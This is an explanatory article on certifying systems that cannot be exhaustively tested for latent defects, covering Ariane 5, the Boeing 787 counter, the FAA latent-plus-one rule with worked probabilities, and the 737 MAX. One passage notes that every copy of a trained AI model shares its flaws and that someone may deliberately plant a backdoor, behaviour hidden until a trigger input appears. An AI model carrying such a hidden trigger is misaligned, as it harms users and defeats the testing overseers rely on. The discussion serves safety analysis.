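# Certifying the safety of systems that cannot be exhaustively tested for latent defects

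## What a latent defect is and why testing can miss it

A latent defect is an undetected flaw in a design, a computer program or a trained model. A system with such a flaw can work normally through years of tests and ordinary use, and do harm only when something else goes wrong or an unusual condition arises. These flaws are a particular worry in airliners, nuclear reactors and cars, where regulators have had to decide when to approve a system that no amount of testing can show to be free of them. Developers of AI models now face a similar problem.

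A pressure tank can have a hidden defect that makes an accident more likely. Suppose the tank has a main relief valve and a backup that should open if the main one does not, and the backup rusts shut. The main valve still works and the gauges read normally, so the operators have no reason to look at the backup. The plant is now one fault away from an accident instead of two, and it stays that way for months until the main valve jams and the backup fails to open.

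Aviation engineers call the rusted backup valve a latent failure. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on the safety of airliner systems, defines a latent failure as one that is not detected or announced when it occurs. The valve once worked and then stopped. If the designer had specified a valve too small for the job, the tank would have had a latent defect from its first day, and replacing the valve with another of the same type would not have fixed it.

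Hidden conditions of this sort played a part in the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. When the main feedwater pumps stopped, three emergency pumps started automatically, but no water reached the steam generators because a valve on each of the two emergency lines was closed. Workers had closed both valves two days earlier for a routine test. *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, from the President's Commission, gives as one likely explanation that nobody reopened them. Two panel lights showed that the valves were closed, but a maintenance tag covered one light, and no one knows why the operators missed the other. They found the problem after eight minutes, and the Commission judged that the delay had no significant effect on the outcome. The serious damage resulted from a relief valve on the reactor's cooling system that stuck open for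 2 hours and 22 minutes. A panel light showed only that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, but the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut.

How much risk a latent failure adds depends heavily on how long it can stay hidden. Exposure time is the time between one confirmation that an item works and the next. Suppose the backup valve on the tank sticks at random about once in 100,000 hours, and a crew tests it every 1,000 hours. The chance that it has already stuck is about 1% just before a test and averages about 0.5% over the whole interval. If the main valve also fails about once in 100,000 hours, it will fail with the backup already stuck about once in 20 million hours. With a test every 10 hours, the same valves would fail this way only about once in 2 billion hours.

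That calculation assumes that each valve has a failure rate and that the two valves fail independently. Both assumptions are reasonable for rust but much harder to defend for a design mistake.

### Failures, errors and identical copies

The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part no longer works as intended. For example, a bearing wears out or a wire breaks in one machine at one time. With enough machines in service, engineers can count these events and estimate a rate. An error is a mistake people make in requirements, design, implementation, operation or maintenance. The FAA notes that errors may cause failures but does not count them as failures.

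Most of the difficulty of the subject comes from this distinction. A design error is in every copy of the product from the start, but it has no effect until particular conditions occur. An engineer who knew what those conditions were would correct the design, so there is usually no sensible way to estimate how often they arise, and therefore no equivalent of the "once in 100,000 hours" used in the valve calculation.

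The traditional defence against failures is redundancy, which means providing more than one independent way to perform the same function. Regulators require it through the single-failure criterion, which Electropedia, an international vocabulary of electrical engineering, defines as a requirement that a system can do its task in the presence of any single failure. For airliners, the FAA tells designers to assume that any single component will fail during any one flight, regardless of the probability, and to show that the result is not catastrophic.

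A second copy of the same unit is an excellent defence against random failures. If one unit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, two independent units have a 1 in 100 million chance of both failing in that hour. But the second copy adds no protection against an error built into the unit, because it contains the same error and generally meets the same conditions at the same moment.

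The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, is a clear example. The rocket carried two inertial reference systems to measure its attitude and movement, one active and one on standby for reliability, with identical hardware and software. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, the standby unit stopped. The active unit stopped roughly 0.05 seconds later for the same reason, according to extracts from the official inquiry hosted by Universität Bielefeld. The rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded.

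The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss of the rocket to a single calculation, which failed because a value related to horizontal velocity was too large to convert into an integer. Programmers had identified seven variables at risk of this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload under 80%, and reasoned that those three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety, which was wrong for this one. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked, and the calculation belonged to an alignment routine that Ariane 5 did not need after lift-off.

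Neither unit had a physical fault. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor whenever it detected an exception, meaning an operation it could not complete. This rule makes sense if the cause is a random hardware failure, since the other unit can take over. The Board blamed the Ariane programme's culture of addressing only random hardware failures.

Boeing found a similar flaw in its 787 airliner before it caused an accident. Each of the aircraft's generator control units contains a software counter that overflows after 248 days of continuous power and puts the unit into a failsafe mode. According to an FAA order in the Federal Register (2015), if all four main units had been switched on at the same time, they would all shut down together 248 days later, in any phase of flight. The aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, and the crew could lose control. (The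 order does not describe the counter, but 2<sup>31</sup> hundredths of a second is 248.55 days, so it is probably a signed 32-bit counter that ticks a hundred times a second.) The FAA told operators to switch the power off at least every 120 days, which it estimated would take one hour of work and cost $85. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) later required new software. As on Ariane, the danger came from a protective response, since a shutdown that is safe for one unit is disastrous when all of them do it at once.

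Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several channels fail from one shared cause, such as the same software defect. Older equipment had common-cause failures too. The International Atomic Energy Agency links those in analogue systems to slow processes such as corrosion and wear, which presumably gave inspectors some chance to notice, whereas a software defect gives no such warning. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides staff reviews of digital control systems, lists identical copies of software as one source of vulnerability and states that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely these failures are.

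The FAA deals with the problem partly by defining a single failure to include any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent. By that definition, Ariane's two shutdowns were one failure, so the spare unit did not satisfy the single-failure criterion. The definition rightly puts the burden of proof on the applicant, but it leaves open how anyone would prove that two programs fail independently.

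One answer is diversity, which means using redundant channels with different designs so that one flaw is less likely to defeat them all. US nuclear rules, as the NRC quotes them, require two independent systems for controlling the chain reaction. The two must use different design principles, and one must use control rods. How much diversity protects software has to be determined empirically. Two teams working from the same mistaken requirement can build the same flaw into their software.

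### Why nobody can run every test

If an error is in the program from the start, it may seem that enough testing must find it. For very small programs this is true. Take a program that reads two 32-bit numbers and returns an answer. Each number can have 2<sup>32</sup> values, about 4.3 billion, so the number of possible pairs is

2<sup>32</sup> × 2<sup>32</sup> = 2<sup>64</sup> ≈ 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>.

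At a billion tests a second, trying them all takes about 585 years.

As inputs are added, the number of tests soon outgrows what more computers can handle. A million machines, each running a billion tests a second, could test every combination of two 32-bit inputs in a little over five hours. A third 32-bit input would multiply the work by 4.3 billion, and the same machines would need about 2.5 million years. Real control software reads many more than three inputs. Testers also need a way to know the correct output in every case, because otherwise they can't tell which tests failed.

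All this leaves out internal state, meaning whatever a program stores from one moment to the next. For example, the flaw in the 787's counter depended on how long the control unit had been on, not on unusual inputs. A tester could have fed the unit every possible combination of readings on its first day of power and found nothing wrong, and a laboratory that restarted its equipment every week would never have reached day 248.

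Whether a defect shows itself can also depend on the computer's surroundings. On 28 November 2025, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls of its A320 family. According to EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety regulator, a software update to one onboard computer had introduced the weakness, and an event on a JetBlue flight on 30 October revealed it. Airbus asked airlines to change software or hardware on around 6,000 aircraft (ch-aviation, *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*, 2025). The aircraft type's long safety record was weak evidence that the updated software was safe, because most of that record predated the update.

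In practice, testers try a sample of normal values, extreme values and cases they know from experience to be troublesome. They assume that the program treats similar inputs in similar ways, but latent defects often occur where that assumption fails. If one pair out of the 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> gives a wrong answer, a trillion random tests have about 1 chance in 18 million of hitting it. Statistical testing can still support a claim that failures are rare in normal use, but the amount of testing needed grows quickly as the claimed failure rate falls.

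Tests can miss even a defect that is practical to find when the people who plan them share the assumptions of the people who wrote the software. In the Ariane case, the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that a ground test with simulated signals for the Ariane 5 flight path would have exposed the error, but nobody ran one. The specification for the inertial units did not include the new rocket's trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave it out. In the large simulations of complete flights, engineers replaced the real units with software stand-ins, reasoning that the units had already qualified on their own and had flown on Ariane 4.

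### Certification and development assurance

Certification is a regulator's formal finding that a product meets the safety rules that apply to it. For an airliner, the manufacturer proposes how to show that the design complies, using some mix of analysis, design reviews, ground tests, simulator tests and flight tests, and the FAA decides whether the manufacturer has shown it. In other fields, the manufacturer often presents a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In both cases, the regulator approves an argument about the system, and test results are one part of the evidence.

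Engineers traditionally found design errors through exhaustive tests and direct inspection, and the FAA still accepts these methods for simple systems that perform few functions. For complex or highly integrated systems, it says exhaustive testing might be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states the system can be in, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. The NRC goes further and holds that digital control systems, apart from a few relatively simple ones, cannot be fully tested.

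The FAA instead accepts development assurance, which means planned checks during development that give confidence that people have found and corrected the errors. Developers write down all the requirements, including safety requirements that arise from interactions between systems. They check that these requirements are complete and correct, then verify that the design meets them and that a fault in one place cannot spread. The worse the possible effect on the aircraft, the more rigorous the checks must be. Industry standards, such as DO-178 for software and ARP 4754 for aircraft and their systems, provide the details.

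This is a reasonable response when adequate testing is impossible, but it produces a different kind of evidence. Engineers can calculate a failure rate from a count of valve failures, but a record of careful reviews only gives them reason to think that few errors remain, and there is no agreed way to turn that into a probability. The evidence also depends heavily on the requirements. The supplier of Ariane's inertial units followed its specification, including the instruction to shut down, so a perfect check of the units against the specification would have passed them. Only a check of the specification against the flight the rocket was actually going to make would have caught the problem. The Ariane programme had treated software as correct until it was shown to be faulty, and the Inquiry Board recommended that engineers instead treat it as faulty until the best available methods show it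 to be correct.

Trained models make each of these difficulties worse. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical parameters that a training process adjusts automatically. A reviewer can trace a line of flight software back to the requirement it serves, but usually can't trace a requirement to a particular set of parameters. The number of possible inputs is also far greater than 10<sup>19</sup>. If a model reads text in units drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10<sup>500</sup> possible inputs just 100 units long. Every running copy of a model has the same parameters, so a flaw in one copy is present in all of them, as with the two units on Ariane. Someone may also have deliberately added the flaw as a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present.

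Regulators deal with hidden failures of physical parts by assuming that the failure has already happened, then asking what else would have to go wrong and how likely that is. Since 2024, a US airliner rule has allowed, under strict conditions, some designs in which a hidden failure and one more would be catastrophic. Can the same reasoning work for an error that is present in every copy and has no failure rate or known trigger? Can it work for a deployed AI model?

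## The airliner rule for a hidden failure followed by one more

The latent-plus-one rule is paragraph (b)(5) of 14 CFR 25.1309, the US regulation on the safety of airliner equipment and systems. It covers designs in which two failures together would be catastrophic and either one could stay hidden for more than one flight. The regulation's current text took effect on 26 September 2024. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the notice that introduced the text, explains that the agency could previously certify such designs. Those designs had to meet an overall probability target, but no regulation directly limited how long an aircraft could fly one failure away from catastrophe.

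The rule applies to manufacturers seeking approval for a new type of airliner. Types already in service only have to meet the standards under which the FAA approved them, unless the manufacturer makes a change significant enough for the newer standards to apply. Most passengers will probably keep flying for many years in aircraft that never had to meet the rule.

### From single faults to one in a billion

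In the early years of aviation, regulators judged each system against the single-failure criterion or the broader fail-safe design concept, which also covers combinations of failures. Later aircraft had many more systems whose loss would be catastrophic, and the FAA needed a way to judge whether their redundancy was adequate. It began to assign probabilities to failures in a circular dated 7 September 1982.

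The best known of these numbers comes from Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of them. Adding up the risk from every hazard was impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total:

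10<sup>-6</sup> × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10<sup>-9</sup> per flight hour.

The 10% and the 100 were not measured. The FAA has kept the figure because it considers the safety aircraft have achieved in service acceptable. It does not treat the figure as a goal or forecast for accident rates.

The corresponding phrase in the regulation is "extremely improbable", which means that nobody expects the condition to occur in the whole operating life of all aircraft of the type. If a type had 5,000 aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, they would fly 375 million hours in total, and a failure condition exactly at the 10<sup>-9</sup> limit would have about a 31% chance of occurring at least once. The FAA treats the calculation as supporting evidence only, so a low calculated probability does not make a design acceptable if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

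When the FAA wrote the system safety regulation in 1970, it inadvertently dropped the single-failure criterion, the general ban on catastrophic single failures. Manufacturers kept observing the ban, and the FAA made it explicit for flight controls in 1970 and for engines in 1977. The 2024 text states it for airliner systems in general, with a few exceptions that other regulations cover.

The 10<sup>-9</sup> target is an average over every flight of every aircraft of the type, which is a serious weakness when dealing with latent failures. At any moment, a few aircraft have a latent failure in a given system and are much more dangerous than the average, while most have none and are safer. Neither the crew nor the airline knows which aircraft have the failure.

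### The rudder valve on USAir Flight 427

On 8 September 1994, USAir Flight 427, a Boeing 737-300, was manoeuvring to land at Pittsburgh when its rudder swung left as far as the force of the air allowed. The aircraft went out of control and crashed, killing all 132 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) spent longer investigating the crash than any other aviation accident in its 32-year history. In *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain, USAir Flight 427, Boeing 737-300, N513AU* (1999), the NTSB concluded that the rudder had most likely moved in the opposite direction to the pilots' command.

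Investigators blamed a jam in the servo valve that directs hydraulic fluid to the rudder's power unit. The valve has a primary slide that moves inside a secondary slide, which moves inside a housing. Each slide was supposed to compensate if the other stuck. On Flight 427, the secondary slide most likely stuck to the housing away from its neutral position. When a pilot then pressed a rudder pedal, the primary slide travelled past its normal range, and the rudder went the wrong way.

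The NTSB found that such a jam could happen without leaving obvious physical evidence, perhaps because of tight clearances, temperature effects, particles in the fluid or something unknown. The investigators had to rely on the cockpit voice recording, computer simulations and an analysis of the pilots' behavior. According to AVweb's *USAir 427*, Boeing objected that a theoretical explanation can become the official probable cause only if conclusive evidence supports it. The pilots' union maintained that some jams of this kind leave no marks.

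Two other cases make the NTSB's explanation more convincing. The agency assigned the same cause to a 737 crash at Colorado Springs in 1991 and to a 1996 incident on an Eastwind Airlines 737. The crash killed all 25 people on board, Flight International reported. In the Eastwind incident, the rudder moved right when the captain commanded left, but the aircraft landed safely.

The NTSB judged that the valve was "not reliably redundant", so pilots and airlines had been relying on a protection that could disappear without warning. But Flight 427 is an imperfect example of a latent failure followed by one more. The NTSB did not establish that the slide had jammed before the flight, and the jam needed only an ordinary pedal input, which is not a failure, to become catastrophic. By the FAA's definitions, this was a catastrophe caused by a single failure, which the regulation now prohibits outright.

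The FAA's example of the two-failure pattern is Lauda Air Flight 004, which crashed in Thailand in 1991 after a thrust reverser, a device that slows an aircraft on the runway, deployed in flight. (The FAA's notice misdates the crash to 1994.) The FAA afterwards ordered a third lock for the reverser system, so that the same accident would take three failures instead of two.

After the USAir investigation, US operators refitted their 737s with redesigned valves. The NTSB expected the new design to prevent this kind of reversal but warned that other faults in the rudder system could still lead to a loss of control. It also asked the FAA to require a "reliably redundant" rudder system on all 737s, as Lopez reported for Flightglobal. The FAA says its 2024 changes address a related recommendation for future airliners, among others, by revising the requirements for flight controls.

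### Agreeing on a rule

During the 1990s the FAA set up working groups on engines, flight controls, structural loads and system design. Each proposed criteria for managing latent failures, but the criteria were inconsistent. In 2006, after discussions with the European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities, the FAA asked a new group to write one set for the whole aircraft. That group finished in May 2010. Among other things, it recommended capping the probability of a latent failure at 1 in 1,000 where that failure and one more would together cause a catastrophe.

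Europe's regulator, EASA, adopted the criteria on 10 January 2020. The FAA published its proposal in December 2022 and the final rule on 27 August 2024, more than 14 years after the working group finished. By then, manufacturers seeking European approval for a new airliner already had to meet almost the same requirements.

### What the rule requires

Paragraph (b)(1) covers catastrophic failure conditions, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. Each must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure. A manufacturer cannot get around the ban on single failures by calculating that one is very unlikely, because the FAA does not consider such estimates reliable. There are narrow exceptions, such as a failure so implausible that no experienced engineer would expect it ever to happen, but applicants cannot use probabilities to argue for this one. Paragraphs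 (b)(2) and (b)(3) set weaker targets for less severe outcomes, about 10<sup>-7</sup> per flight hour for hazardous conditions and 10<sup>-5</sup> for major ones.

Paragraph (b)(4) covers significant latent failures, meaning hidden failures that would have hazardous or catastrophic results in combination with other specific failures or events. Manufacturers must eliminate them as far as practical, often by adding a monitor that warns the crew when a part fails, since a failure that sets off a warning is no longer latent.

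If eliminating a hidden failure is impractical, the manufacturer must minimise how long it can stay hidden. The FAA prefers checks built into the design, such as an automatic self-test at power-up, to maintenance tasks at long intervals. Its circular, AC 25.1309-1B, accepts a design if the failure cannot stay hidden for more than one flight, or if the failure rate multiplied by the exposure time is no more than 1/1000. A manufacturer can exceed 1/1000 if it shows that meeting the limit is impractical. For example, frequent checks might require complicated work on the flight line, where mechanics would be more likely to make a mistake than in a maintenance facility.

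The requirement exempts systems that would still satisfy (b)(1) and (b)(2) with the latent failure assumed present. Suppose three independent units perform a vital function, any one of them is enough, and each fails about once in 100,000 hours. If one has already failed unnoticed, a catastrophe would still take two more failures, and the chance of both in the same hour is 10<sup>-10</sup>, a tenth of the permitted figure. That chance does not depend on how long the first failure has been hidden, so forcing the manufacturer to find it sooner would achieve little.

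Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, asked for this exemption, and the European rule does not contain it. Under the US text, a two-failure design apparently cannot use the exemption, because once the latent failure is assumed present, one further failure would be catastrophic, and (b)(1) forbids that.

Two-failure designs have to satisfy (b)(5) instead. The manufacturer must first show that additional fault tolerance, such as a monitor for the hidden failure or another backup, is impractical. This is the loosest part of the rule, because it sets no numerical threshold and the FAA accepts arguments from experience and engineering judgement. Boeing, Gulfstream and industry associations suggested that the FAA define common terms in its airliner standards, including "impractical", but the FAA declined.

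The rule then limits the residual probability, which is the chance of catastrophe once the latent failure has happened. The manufacturer adds up the rates of all the active (evident) failures that would be catastrophic in that condition. The total must be "remote", which the FAA interprets as no more than about 10<sup>-5</sup> per flight hour, or about a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster in each hour of flight.

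The remaining condition limits how likely the aircraft is to be in that state. For each active failure, the probabilities of all the latent failures that could combine with it must add up to no more than 1/1000. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, at most about one would have such a hidden failure at any given time.

### The arithmetic

The calculation starts like the one for the relief valves, with the failure rate multiplied by the exposure time. For a part that fails once in a million hours and gets a check every 1,000 hours, the probability of a hidden failure just before a check is

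10<sup>-6</sup> × 1,000 = 10<sup>-3</sup>,

which is exactly the 1/1000 limit. Suppose the other part, whose failure is evident, also fails once in a million hours. The probability of the catastrophe is then

10<sup>-3</sup> × 10<sup>-6</sup> = 10<sup>-9</sup> per flight hour,

and the design passes.

If the active failure rate is 10<sup>-5</sup> per hour, the design still satisfies both numerical limits in (b)(5), but the product is 10<sup>-8</sup>, ten times the target in (b)(1). One remedy is to check the latent part every 100 hours, which lowers the probability that it has failed to 10<sup>-4</sup> and returns the product to 10<sup>-9</sup>. These figures are slightly pessimistic because they use the probability at the end of the interval, which is about twice the average.

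The new limits are needed even though every design must also meet the 10<sup>-9</sup> target. All four designs in this table meet the target, but only two comply with the latent-plus-one rule.

| Probability that the latent failure is present | Active failure rate per hour | Product per hour | Result under (b)(5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>-2</sup> | 10<sup>-7</sup> | 10<sup>-9</sup> | Fails: latent failure too likely |
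| 10<sup>-3</sup> | 10<sup>-6</sup> | 10<sup>-9</sup> | Passes |
| 10<sup>-4</sup> | 10<sup>-5</sup> | 10<sup>-9</sup> | Passes |
| 10<sup>-5</sup> | 10<sup>-4</sup> | 10<sup>-9</sup> | Fails: residual probability too high |

In the top row, one aircraft in 100 flies without its backup, and safety depends almost entirely on the other part being as reliable as the manufacturer believes. In the bottom row, the hidden failure is very rare, but an aircraft that has it would have about a 1% chance of disaster over 100 hours of flight. The FAA acknowledges that failure rates are often uncertain, so it makes sense for a design not to depend on one extreme number.

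### The FAA's worked example

The FAA's circular includes a fuller example for an aircraft whose average flight lasts 2.5 hours. Any of seven combinations of failures would cause the same catastrophe. Failures whose names begin with A are active, and those whose names begin with L are latent.

| Combination | Active failure rate per hour | Probability that each latent failure is present | Probability per flight | Result under (b)(5) |
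|---|---|---|---|---|
| A001 and L001 | 1 × 10<sup>-7</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>-3</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>-9</sup> | Fails: above 1/1000 |
| A002 and L003 | 2 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 5.0 × 10<sup>-10</sup> | Fails: residual probability |
| A004 and L003 | 1 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>-10</sup> | Fails: residual probability |
| A004 and L005 | 1 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>-10</sup> | Passes |
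| A002 and A005 | 2 × 10<sup>-5</sup>; 1 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | None | 1.25 × 10<sup>-10</sup> | Does not apply: nothing latent |
| A003 and L004 | 6.5 × 10<sup>-7</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>-12</sup> | Passes |
| A002, L001 and L002 | 2 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>-3</sup>; 5 × 10<sup>-4</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>-10</sup> | Does not apply: three failures |

The seven probabilities add up to about 2.2 × 10<sup>-9</sup> per flight, or about 8.9 × 10<sup>-10</sup> per flight hour for a 2.5-hour flight. The design as a whole therefore meets the 10<sup>-9</sup> target, but three of the four combinations that contribute most to the risk break the latent-plus-one rule.

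L001 fails about four times in a million hours, and the airline checks it every 1,000 hours, so the probability that it has failed reaches about 4 in 1,000 by the next check. Checking every 250 hours would reduce this to about 1 in 1,000. The manufacturer would not have to change the part, but the airline would pay for four times as many checks.

The problem with L003 is harder to fix. It is already checked every 10 hours, which is every fourth flight, and the probability that it has failed is a hundred times below the limit for that probability. But once it has failed, either A002 or A004 would be catastrophic, and together they occur at a rate of 3 × 10<sup>-5</sup> per hour. A004 alone is just within the limit for this rate, but the FAA requires manufacturers to add the two together, and the sum exceeds the limit. Checking L003 every five hours would not change this sum, because the calculation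 assumes that L003 has already failed. The manufacturer would have to make the active parts more reliable, add another layer of protection, or ensure that a failure of L003 could never stay hidden for more than one flight, which would take it outside (b)(5).

The limits are slightly flexible. The FAA says that a value within a factor of two can still count as "on the order of" 10<sup>-5</sup>, and one within a factor of three as "on the order of" 10<sup>-9</sup>. The circular marks A002 as non-compliant. With this flexibility it might pass on its own, but A002 and A004 together would not.

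All these calculations assume people carry out the checks on time. Paragraph (e) of the regulation therefore requires manufacturers to establish mandatory maintenance tasks where needed to prevent the dangerous conditions, and to list them among the aircraft's airworthiness limitations. The FAA illustrates the need with Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed off California on 31 January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. Insufficient lubrication had let a critical part of the tail's trim mechanism wear out much faster than it should have.

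### The dispute over 1 in 1,000

The FAA's 2022 proposal would have applied the 1/1000 limit far more widely. Under (b)(4), if a manufacturer could not practically eliminate a significant latent failure, it would have had to keep the probability of that failure within 1/1000 between inspections, unless it proved that this was impractical too.

Garmin objected that the limit would apply no matter how many other failures had to happen before anyone was in danger. This is a good argument when failures are independent. Suppose a hidden failure matters only if three other parts have also failed, and each of those has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having failed. Even if the hidden failure were certain, the chance that all three others had failed would be 1 in a billion, so spending money to find it sooner would improve safety very little. The argument is weaker if a shared cause could disable several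 of the parts at once, although inspecting one part more often might not solve that problem.

Other commenters wanted the US rule to match Europe's, which had no 1/1000 limit in this paragraph. Brazil's and Canada's regulators and the manufacturer Bombardier asked the FAA to remove the limit, and EASA asked why the two rules differed. The FAA's proposal also went further than its 2010 advisory working group, which had recommended the limit only for catastrophes caused by two failures.

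The FAA gave way and moved the limit for other latent failures into its circular as one acceptable way to comply. The circular is not legally binding, and manufacturers can propose a different method. The limit for two-failure catastrophes remains in the regulation. This division seems sensible, because in those cases one hidden failure removes all the aircraft's protection.

Garmin also questioned the cost, arguing that the FAA had left out the expense of redesigning conventional systems that had long been acceptable, and of negotiating with the agency over whether a manufacturer had minimised a latent failure. It doubted that the FAA had justified applying the new criteria to systems that had never had to meet them, and wanted the agency to measure costs against the existing US regulation.

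The FAA replied that the right comparison was with the European rule, which was already in force. Because manufacturers had to comply with that rule anyway, it said, a closely matching US rule would add minimal cost at most, and a single set of requirements would save them money. It added that its analysis of a separate regulation, on modified aircraft, already covered the cost of negotiating over latency.

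This answers a narrower question than Garmin raised. If Europe has already imposed a cost, copying the European rule adds little to it, but that does not show that the requirement was worth its cost. The FAA's case for the safety benefit rests more on accidents such as Lauda Air 004 than on its cost figures.

### What the definitions leave out

Every number in the latent-plus-one rule is the probability of a failure, and the FAA does not count errors as failures. The valves that workers apparently forgot to reopen at Three Mile Island would not have been latent failures under these definitions, because nothing was wrong with the valves. Neither would the Ariane 5 software, because it ran as programmed.

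In its circular, the FAA tells manufacturers to consider mistakes in requirements, design, implementation and maintenance, and to assess whether one mistake could make several parts fail together. It relies on development assurance to address these mistakes, and it does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew or maintenance errors. A software error therefore has no entry in the 1/1000 sum. It is hard to see what the entry could be, since no routine check restores the software to a state without the error.

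The FAA also concluded that it was not practical to calculate the probability of one physical hazard, a flight control jammed by a loose object, ice or corrosion. Manufacturers had generally been unable to show that such jams were extremely improbable. The FAA therefore excluded them from 25.1309(b) and wrote a separate requirement in 25.671, the regulation on flight controls. The manufacturer must assume that the jam happens and show that the aircraft can still land safely. Any further failures that could prevent a safe landing must have a combined probability of no more than 1/1000. The only exception is for jams immediately before touchdown, when there may be no time to recover. For these, the manufacturer must minimise the risk as far as practical.

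The requirement for jams shows that a regulator can do without a failure rate if the designer can make the aircraft survive the failure. This approach will matter for AI models, whose hidden flaws also have no known rate.

The assessment also excludes deliberate acts. The FAA requires designers to consider external events such as gusts, lightning and bird strikes, but its definition of these events leaves out sabotage and other intentional acts. Boeing asked the agency to state that safety assessments need not cover collisions, intentional or not. The FAA left the definition unchanged, saying it already excluded intentional collisions.

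It makes sense to treat sabotage separately because the arithmetic multiplies probabilities on the assumption that the failures are independent, and a saboteur can make them happen together. Someone who knew about a hidden failure could wait for it and then cause the other one. The FAA's circular refers manufacturers to separate industry standards on airworthiness security, which are not part of the 10<sup>-9</sup> calculation.

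The rule also depends on the earlier safety assessment, because paragraph (b)(5) applies only to conditions that the assessment has classified as catastrophic. If the manufacturer gives a dangerous condition a lower rating, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX, these limits do not apply.

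## The Boeing 737 MAX: a hidden sensor fault and a wrong severity rating

Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, also a 737 MAX, crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. On each flight, one sensor gave a false reading, and an automatic function that depended on that sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

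The FAA had banned catastrophic single failures in flight controls since 1970, yet it certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Boeing had concluded that pilots could handle a false activation of MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, and had rated that failure "major", two levels below catastrophic.

### How one sensor could move the tail

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a high angle, known as the angle of attack. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose when the angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches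 on the control wheel. If the angle-of-attack reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again.

The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors and two flight control computers, but only one computer ran MCAS on each flight, and it used only the sensor on its own side. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, Boeing could have considered using both sensors, but the "major" rating did not require it.

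Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6°. During flight testing the company extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5°. That limit applied to each activation, and each one started from the stabiliser's current position, so several in a row could move it much further.

### A miscalibrated sensor and a missing alert

From 26 October, fault flags appeared on the captain's speed and altitude displays on several flights of the Lion Air aircraft, because its left angle-of-attack sensor became unreliable in the cold. On 28 October, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the sensor with one that Xtra Aerospace had repaired. Bellamy (2019) reported that the replacement read about 21° too high and that Lion Air's maintenance team did not detect the error.

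The maintenance manual required a test after installation. The engineer in Denpasar did not have the recommended equipment, so he or she used the manual's alternative method, which involves moving the sensor's vane to three positions and checking the angles on a computer. The engineer said the result was satisfactory but did not record the values, and the photographs offered as evidence showed a different aircraft. The NTSB and Boeing later tried the same test with a sensor deliberately set 33° off, and the computer flagged it. KNKT concluded that the test could have revealed a 21° error, but could not establish that the engineer had carried it out successfully.

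MCAS activated repeatedly on the next flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit pointed out that the aircraft was diving. The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem and switch off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. They then flew on to Jakarta, adjusting the stabiliser by hand.

The captain reported that the two sides' speed and altitude readings disagreed, but did not report the uncommanded stabiliser movement or the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall and had been running for the whole flight. An engineer in Jakarta followed a procedure for the reported symptoms. That procedure did not include checking the angle-of-attack values, and the engineer released the aircraft, which crashed the next morning.

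An "AOA DISAGREE" alert in the cockpit should have warned the pilots about the sensor. Boeing's certified design included this alert on every 737 MAX, but the software, written by a subcontractor, enabled it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator. Lion Air had not chosen that option. Neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed the mistake before the aircraft entered service.

Boeing found the defect soon afterwards, decided that it was not a safety issue and scheduled the correction for the next update of the display software. One reason was that mechanics would still get other alerts, such as those for a stuck or bent sensor. This reason was weak in the Lion Air case, because a miscalibrated vane can move freely and still give the wrong angle. KNKT judged that the crew from Denpasar would most likely have reported the alert, and that the corresponding maintenance procedure would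 have found the bad sensor.

The aircraft flew only twice with that sensor, so more frequent routine inspections would probably not have helped. The missing alert was a longer-lasting latent defect, since it affected every aircraft without the optional indicator from delivery onward.

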